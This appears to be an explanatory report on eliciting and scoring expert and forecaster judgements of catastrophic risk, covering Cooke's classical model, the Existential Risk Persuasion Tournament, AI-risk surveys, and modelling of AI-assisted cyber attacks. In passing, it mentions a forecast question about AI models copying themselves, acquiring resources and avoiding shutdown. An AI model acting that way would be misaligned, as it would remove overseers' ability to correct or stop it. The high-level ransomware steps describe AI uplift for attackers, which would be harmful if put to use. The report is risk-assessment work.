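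Cooke (2008) argued in *Response to discussants* that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin that has landed five heads and five tails. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. The record supports them equally, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1. The weighted forecast for tails drops to 32%, and the test then scores that forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads to 32% in the same way.

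Cooke instead split the seed questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Across 13 studies, performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. The probability of winning at least 20 by luck is 0.0047, not the 0.0012 he reported, which is the probability of winning at least 21. Two comparisons from the same panel are also not fully independent, so the evidence was somewhat weaker than he reported, though still better than Clemen's test suggested.

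Later researchers used many more splits. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies:

| Comparison | Studies in which performance weights won | Average ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colson and Cooke | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 42 of 49 | 1.63 |

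The larger set includes the smaller one, so their results are not independent. Even so, 42 wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely if the methods were equally good. The ratio compares the product of the calibration and information scores, and the gain came from information, because performance weights produced narrower ranges. The loss of calibration was modest. In the 49 studies, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on new questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.

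This is probably an improvement for someone planning a budget, but someone designing a sea wall may care more about how often the water rises above the range, and could reasonably prefer equal weights. Performance weighting doesn't always get the better combined score either. In one study of surgical procedures in San Diego, equal weights scored better whatever share of the seed questions Colson and Cooke used to set the performance weights.

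The experts' middle estimates also became more accurate, mostly because of asking for ranges and pooling them properly rather than because of weighting. On the seed questions in the 49 studies, simply averaging the experts' middle estimates produced 1.46 times the error of pooling their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error of pooling them with performance weights. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error that remained after equal-weight pooling by about 12%.

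Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts who scored well were just lucky by shuffling the answers. For each study they created 1,000 artificial panels, in which each imaginary expert received answers drawn at random from different real experts. If skill did not persist from one question to the next, the real panels would look much like the shuffled ones. By chance alone, a real panel's average calibration score should exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences could be noise in about a fifth of panels.

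### How many seed questions are enough?

The classical model typically uses between eight and fifteen seed questions. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that adding more does not significantly affect the experts' weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) includes an objection from Bolger and Rowe, who consider ten questions too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

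Ben's improved result supports their objection. His 90% ranges missed the answer on four of the ten questions, yet his calibration score of 0.10 would pass a test at the usual 5% level. Ten questions can identify a badly overconfident expert, but they are too few to rank two reasonable experts reliably.

Small differences in the scores can still shift nearly all the weight. In the 2024 study *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions. Only two, both surgical residents, had calibration scores above 0.05, and together they received 93% of the weight. Across the cases, the pooled estimates of the risk of death within 30 days ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with performance weights.

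Seed questions may also provide less evidence than their number suggests when their answers are related. If ten questions ask about economic growth in ten countries during a year with an unexpected recession, an expert with sensible ranges could be too high on all ten because of that one event. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated related questions and found that the standard test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. He also examined three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth, whose 18 to 21 seed questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

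More questions of the same kind may not solve this. In Calleo's model, if the correlation between any two questions is at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than about 15 independent questions. Questions about different places, periods and kinds of quantity would be better.

### The ice-sheet studies

Ice-sheet collapse is a natural subject for elicitation because nobody has watched a large ice sheet collapse, satellites have tracked the ice for only a few decades, and computer models give different estimates of how quickly it could slide into the sea. Two studies of the question, in 2012 and 2018, used Cooke's model.

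In the 2012 study, ten experts answered 11 seed questions. Colson and Cooke's results show how much the choice of weights mattered. When they gave each expert one overall weight, the combined distribution had the same scores as the best single expert, who apparently received all the weight. Equal weights gave an information score of 0.52, compared with 1.55 for the best expert, which corresponds to ranges roughly three times as wide. Part of that width came from the experts' disagreement, because an average has to cover all their answers. The calibration scores were similar, at 0.49 and 0.40, so the seed questions gave little reason to think the narrower ranges were more reliable.

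The 2018 study had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. For warming of 5°C, it gave a middle estimate of 51 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. The 178-centimetre figure probably matters more to coastal planners, but it is harder to check.

Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from zero to 100%. An expert's influence on the answer could therefore depend entirely on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support the weighting method, not any particular set of weights. A planner would need to know how much the 178-centimetre figure changes with the weights.

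### Does the skill carry over?

The tests described so far use some seed questions to predict performance on others. An elicitation is useful only if the experts' skill carries over to the target questions, and researchers can rarely check this because the true values seldom become known. Cooke and colleagues accept that if something peculiar to the seed questions caused the differences between experts, the results might not extend to the targets.

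Some of the skill at answering seed questions probably carries over to questions about catastrophes. An expert who always gives ranges that are too narrow is likely to do the same about a catastrophe, and seed questions can reveal this habit. But seed questions about ordinary conditions can't test whether an expert understands a process that only begins under extraordinary ones. A glaciologist could estimate last year's snowfall very well and still misunderstand how an ice cliff fails.

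They also provide very little evidence about extreme values. In sets of ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should see an answer above their highest number only once every two sets, on average. Suppose an expert is 99.9% sure that the ice sheets will add less than three metres. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the expert's "99.9%" limits fail no more than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 independent seed questions without a miss, which is more than any panel will answer.

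Organisers can bring the questions closer to the experts' experience by asking about the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Experts could estimate how fast a particular glacier would flow if its floating ice shelf disappeared, and similar glaciers that have already lost their ice shelves could provide seed questions with known answers. An analyst would then combine the estimates for each step in an event tree, but might still leave out a step or treat related steps as independent.

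### Morgan's criticisms and the replies

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers elicitation a valuable addition to other evidence, but not for every subject. On some topics, no one has knowledge that could support a prediction. Someone who knows a great deal about a technology may be unable to forecast what it will do, but will still give a number in a careful interview.

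Supporters of the classical model can reply that seed questions test whether experts know what they claim to know, but this works only if the questions resemble the target. If organisers cannot find such questions, they cannot check the experts this way, and the lack of questions may also mean that the field has no basis for predictions. AI risk modellers have reason to worry about this, since Jackson and colleagues list getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among their problems.

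Morgan also discusses overconfidence and the choice of experts. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies would fail a calibration test at the 5% level, which supports his concern. Cooke and colleagues treat this as a reason to measure performance, because most panels include at least one or two people who pass, and equal weights give those who fail the same influence as those who pass. However, averaging many experts' overly narrow ranges can produce a suitably wide one, which helps explain why equal weights did well on calibration.

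In his slides, Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to necessary research. Practitioners largely agree. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends elicitation as one of the few options when a policy decision cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Cooke and colleagues advise against posting questionnaires to many experts and hoping enough reply. They prefer interviews or supervised meetings, where an analyst can ask how each expert reached an answer.

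Morgan also considers purely verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate, which conflicts with the guide to ISO 14971. But a single combined figure can hide a disagreement about how the world works, so organisers can publish each expert's answer beside it. Readers would then see Anna's 1 in 10,000 and Ben's 1 in 100, and could ask what each knew that the other did not.

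## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys on catastrophe

Publishing Anna's estimate of 1 in 10,000 beside Ben's 1 in 100 does not show which is closer to the truth. A forecasting tournament tests people much as Cooke's seed questions do, but on a larger scale. Participants give probabilities for many future events, and the organisers grade their forecasts as the outcomes become known.

Forecasting tournaments became popular through work on ordinary political questions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four large geopolitical tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015 with five university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, found that some of its volunteers were accurate year after year, and called them superforecasters. The questions they forecast usually had an answer within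 two years. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 are harder to score because the question could stay open for decades.

### How a scoring rule works

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is "proper" if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe.

Some obvious rules fail this test. Suppose each forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If she claims to be certain of rain, she can expect 0.7 points, so she does better by exaggerating.

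The logarithmic score is proper. A forecaster who gives an event probability p scores ln(p) if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. If she believes the probability is q, she expects to score:

q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q, so her best choice is to report q. Many tournaments instead use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). It is also proper, and a lower score is better.

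If one forecaster's total logarithmic score is ahead of another's by d, the outcomes favour the first forecaster by odds of eᵈ to 1. A lead of about 3 points means odds of 20 to 1.

### Why rare events need thousands of questions

On everyday questions, the better forecaster can build a 3-point lead quickly. Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while the other always says 40%. The first forecaster gains 0.18 points per question on average, so a 3-point lead takes 16 or 17 questions.

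Now suppose that the true probability is 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says 1 in 1,000 and the other says 1 in 10,000. When an event happens, the better forecaster gains ln(10), or 2.303 points. When it doesn't, she loses about 0.0009 points, because the other forecaster was slightly more confident that nothing would happen. Her average gain per question is:

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014

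Odds of 20 to 1 require a lead of ln(20), or 2.996 points. At an average gain of 0.001403 points per question, reaching that lead takes about 2,100 questions.

Even 2,100 questions might not show which forecaster is right, because only about two of the events will happen on average. There is a 12% chance that none will, in which case the scores would favour the wrong forecaster by almost 7 to 1. The scores would favour the right forecaster by more than 20 to 1 only if at least three events happened, and the chance of that is 36%. The questions also have to be independent, so they could not all be about the effects of one pandemic.

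The Brier score can't usefully distinguish a forecast of 0.001 from one of 0.0001. If one of these is the true probability, the forecaster who gave it has an average advantage of (0.001 − 0.0001)², which is less than a millionth of a point per question. An organiser who ranked people by average Brier score could include a few hundred such questions in a tournament without learning who was good at them.

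### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply these methods to human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project co-founded, recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics to take part.

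*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts on questions with near-term answers. For the distant questions, they could earn bonuses for explanations that persuaded or helped others and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

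The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes. The median forecasts for 2100 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and in its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*:

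| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters and experts were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the experts' figure was eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%.

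The outcome in 2100 will not show which group was right about extinction. Survival would favour the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 6% by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1, and extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction from AI as a priority. The superforecasters were also a selected group, having earned their title on questions where dramatic change is rare. People who usually forecast well by expecting little to happen might do the same on a question where that expectation is wrong.

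### What four months of argument changed

The institute had hoped the two groups would learn from each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the institute's announcement, one described teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex topics. Feedback on a forecast could take more than a week to arrive, by which time the forecaster had forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

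The institute tested this explanation in 2023 with a smaller, more intensive debate about AI, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

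At the start, the worried group put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the groups largely understood each other's arguments by the end but hardly converged. This makes it less likely that participants in the first tournament failed to converge only because they didn't engage. The result is weaker evidence about typical experts, since the organisers had picked people for how strongly they disagreed.

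The two groups made similar long-run forecasts, so much of their dispute was about when AI would become dangerous. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next 1,000 years AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing.

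In the larger tournament, people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. There would be little reason to expect this pattern if each forecast rested only on specialist knowledge of its subject. Karger suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, and an argument about neural networks would not change that belief.

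### Checking the near-term forecasts

The tournament also included questions that could be settled sooner, and by 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Four of the graded questions concerned AI. Three were about test scores, and one was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

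| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected and this pushed up all four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, which is stronger evidence than could be expected from 2,100 questions about rare events. If the four count as one piece of evidence, the odds are more like 2 or 4 to 1.

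Both groups, however, expected clean technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated it more than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

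Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

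The institute had also hoped to use near-term accuracy to decide whose views on extinction deserved more weight. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecast risk were all close to zero. These results don't support dismissing the experts on the grounds that superforecasters are better at forecasting, or dismissing the superforecasters on the grounds that they misjudged AI.

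The lack of a correlation is weak evidence, because 38 questions measure individual skill only roughly. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also asked the public about extinction and found that the wording of the question could change the answer enormously. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures are between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

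In a follow-up survey, the researchers first showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. One was the chance of dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), and another was the chance that a random newborn would become US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance":

| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
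| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first pair of answers differs by a factor of 750,000 and the second by 600,000. No new evidence about AI or anything else caused these differences.

People who answer in percentages may feel that 1% is about the lowest answer they can give, so those who think extinction is "very unlikely" answer between 1% and 5%. The second format makes tiny probabilities easy to write, but its examples could also have lowered the answers. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects.

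The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. At a constant rate, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would give humanity an expected future of more than a billion years, longer than animals have existed on Earth. Most respondents probably had a vague sense that extinction was unlikely and turned it into a number using whatever scale they were given.

It is unclear how much this affects the tournament's participants. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought that experts would be less susceptible because they already had considered views, and superforecasters because they are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's answers changed so much that a much smaller effect would still matter. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 100, their 0.38% for AI would become about 1 in 26,000. Karger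 told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

### Surveys of AI specialists

Surveys can reach far more specialists than a tournament, but the participants usually spend less time on each question, and nobody grades their answers.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.), collected answers from 2,778 of them. Some respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is one way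 for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent, but the more specific description apparently made the danger seem more probable.

The mean answer to the broader question was about 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could report either number as what AI researchers believe.

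The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) follows the same people over time, which makes changes of opinion easier to see. It began in November 2025 with 339 experts.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The most alarming recent figures come from a survey about much smaller catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

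For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad the harm was likely to be by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would continue as they were, and again on the assumption that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity were:

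| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030, with no new measures | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

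Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With pragmatic measures, the first two fell to 12%, but all 24 remained at 5% or more.

These figures are roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the two studies define "catastrophe" differently. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. An expert who expected AI-assisted fraud to cost $150 billion could call it catastrophic without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds in mind. It isn't possible to tell how much of the gap between the studies comes from the definitions and how much from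 the choice of participants.

The five-level scale may also have influenced the answers. An expert with no idea what will happen might spread the points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. The average severity of the top risks was about 3.5 out of 5, and an even split gives 3, so the panel did not simply do this. But experts who started from an even split might not have moved far enough from it. A scale with three levels of catastrophe instead of one could well have produced a higher total probability of catastrophe.

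Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a minority of high estimates can raise substantially, as in the AI Impacts survey. If four-fifths of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the rest put it at 80%, the average is almost 18%, although nobody on the panel gave that estimate. The Delphi experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about risks such as misaligned AI and concentration of power, which have no base rate, than about risks such as cybercrime, which have some past cases.

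The choice of experts could also have raised the figures. Some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own area, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. Someone who has chosen a career in AI-enabled weapons is likely to worry about them more than a colleague who hasn't. Saeri and colleagues mention this possibility, and warn that their panellists were AI risk specialists with no tested record as forecasters.

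Saeri and colleagues reject combining their figures into an overall probability of catastrophe, because they did not ask about it and the risks are probably correlated. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Several of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two.

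The study is more useful for comparing the 24 risks than for estimating the probability of any one of them, because a bias that affects them all in the same way does not change their order. The order at the top is still uncertain, because the five highest average severities ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 and the intervals in the table overlap.

### Forecasting nearer indicators

One partial remedy is to ask forecasters about events that would make extinction more or less likely, instead of about extinction itself. If these events could happen within a few years and have probabilities such as 10% or 40%, rather than 1 in 10,000, a scoring rule can separate good forecasters from bad ones using dozens of questions.

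Choosing events that matter is difficult, and McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a procedure for it in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which earlier events would change that probability, and which further events would change it again. The answers form a tree in which each branch has its own forecast of extinction. Engineers' event trees trace the physical path to an accident, but this kind of tree can include events off that path if learning about them would change someone's forecast.

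Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a certain warning sign by 2030. If it appears, she would raise her forecast to 11%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 1%. Her answers are consistent, because:

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

On average, the answer would move her forecast by 1.8 percentage points. A more dramatic sign might raise her forecast to 50%, but if she sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance of it appearing, checking for it would move her forecast by about 0.1 points on average. McCaslin and colleagues call the expected benefit of an answer its value of information, and express it as a percentage of the maximum possible.

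Eight superforecasters rated 75 questions drawn from the interviews, and 13 of these were compared with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The questions were still not very informative. The best, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The next best, on whether AI systems would take away the rights or property of many people by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year, scored 3.6%. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. The most informative indicators tend to be disasters themselves, so they would give a clear warning only after great harm, and they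 also have no base rate.

The ratings come from only eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk, and describe how they expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues want to check after 2030 whether forecasters update as they predicted.

In the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried participants, the best short-term question they considered would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between their forecasts. One question was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If this happened, the sceptics would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, and their forecast would barely change if it didn't happen.

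The sceptics named in advance an event that would make them ten times as worried, and the other group agreed that it mattered. Someone monitoring for danger can therefore watch for that event without first deciding which group is right about 2100.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

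Tournament organisers could divide forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and ask everyone in the first group to predict the second group's median estimate of extinction risk. They could award a prize for the closest predictions as soon as the second group has answered. A forecaster who expects the second group to be careful and well informed has a reason to study the evidence as they would, so her best guess about their answer may be close to her best guess about the truth.

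That reasoning fails if a forecaster knows something the others don't. If she has good grounds for 5% but expects them to say 1%, she will win by predicting 1%. Organisers can ask for both numbers, but the prize then gives her no reason to take care over the 5%. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. In 2022, most participants in the tournament thought it unlikely that AI would progress as fast as it did, and a forecaster who correctly predicted their scepticism would have scored well on that measure.

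The tournament used this kind of scoring for some of its bonuses. Participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the evidence better, or they may have found the median easier to guess because their own views were close to it and people often assume that others think as they do. The institute is treating skill at predicting others as a possible early sign of accuracy, and plans to compare it with the same people's accuracy on the questions for 2030 and 2050.

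## Quantitative risk models for AI

AI risk modellers start with something an AI system can do, work out the steps by which it could lead to harm, and estimate each step separately, much as engineers do with fault and event trees. They have to describe how the harm would happen, whereas a forecaster can put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% without doing so. Two people who disagree about a model's total can then look for the step that causes the disagreement.

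In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a six-step method for building quantitative risk models for AI. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack. In one, a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company's network, copies its files, locks the originals and demands a ransom.

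### Six steps through a ransomware attack

The modellers first choose which scenarios to study. A cyber scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method, and Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations in their categories. They favoured attacks that had been common and dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. For the cyber study they also dropped near-duplicates and attacks in which AI would hardly help.

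The second step is to split the scenario into four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The modellers split the probability of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. As in the electric shock example, they multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

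Third, the modellers estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers get no useful help from AI. They use incident reports, police and industry statistics and case studies, and an expert reviews the result. Murray and colleagues published their baseline estimates for three steps of an attack on a small company:

| Step | Low estimate | Best guess | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the attackers' code on the company's computers | 20% | 50% | 90% |
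| Gain an administrator's privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collect the company's files | 75% | 90% | 95% |

The modellers warned that the source material for all three was weak. To test the review, they gave an expert twelve probabilities, replaced three with false ones, and told him that some might be false. He objected to all three of the false ones. For the first step in the table, they had raised the best guess to 85%, and he suggested 60%. This is encouraging, but the test used only one expert, and he was looking for large errors. His agreement with the modellers also shows only that their beliefs were close, and both could be wrong.

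The fourth step is to find evidence of what AI adds. Direct measurements are scarce, so the modellers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI systems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI system must detect, exploit or repair. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the nine scenarios depend on it.

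Fifth, experts translate benchmark scores into changes in the factors. They estimate how likely attackers are to complete a given step if they have full access to an AI system and a particular task is the hardest one it can reliably solve. An expert might say 50% without AI, 55% with a system that can solve only the easiest task, and 75% with one that can solve the hardest. The modellers can then use any new AI system's score to read off a value without consulting the experts again.

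The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario had ten factors that depended on AI and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. Following the IDEA protocol, they made the estimates once alone and again after a discussion.

The last step is to combine the estimates. The modellers fit a probability distribution to each expert's range for each factor. For numbers with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use a distribution whose mean is:

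mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

If there are at least 50 criminal groups, most likely 100 and at most 450, the mean is 150. The possibility of a very high number raises the mean well above the best guess.

A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this process many times, and the results form a distribution for the expected annual damage.

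The three steps in the table show why simulating from distributions is better than multiplying the ends of the ranges. The low estimates multiply to 4% and the high ones to 77%, but if their errors are unrelated, the three estimates are unlikely to all be far too high or all be far too low. With distributions fitted to the table, the chance of completing all three steps averages about 28%, and 90% of the simulated values would be between roughly 7% and 55%.

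Here is the whole calculation with invented figures:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected annual damage | $100 million | $324 million | 3.24 |

Expected damage rises to 3.2 times the baseline, although no single factor rises by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way. If the experts had overstated each ratio by 20%, the true figure would be 1.6 times the baseline.

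### What the cyber study found

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025, which could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. They also compared the baseline with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The estimated risk with 2025 AI was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. The hypothetical system raised the estimates further. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

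Human experts estimated the effect of AI only in the scenario about ransomware at small companies, because a single scenario could take up to a month of part-time work. For the others, the modellers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They compared these simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario:

- For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away.
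- For quantities, such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70% lower.
- For the total risk, the humans estimated much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The humans' average for total risk was also above the 75th percentile of their distribution, so a minority of very high values pulled it up. The simulated experts did not show this pattern.

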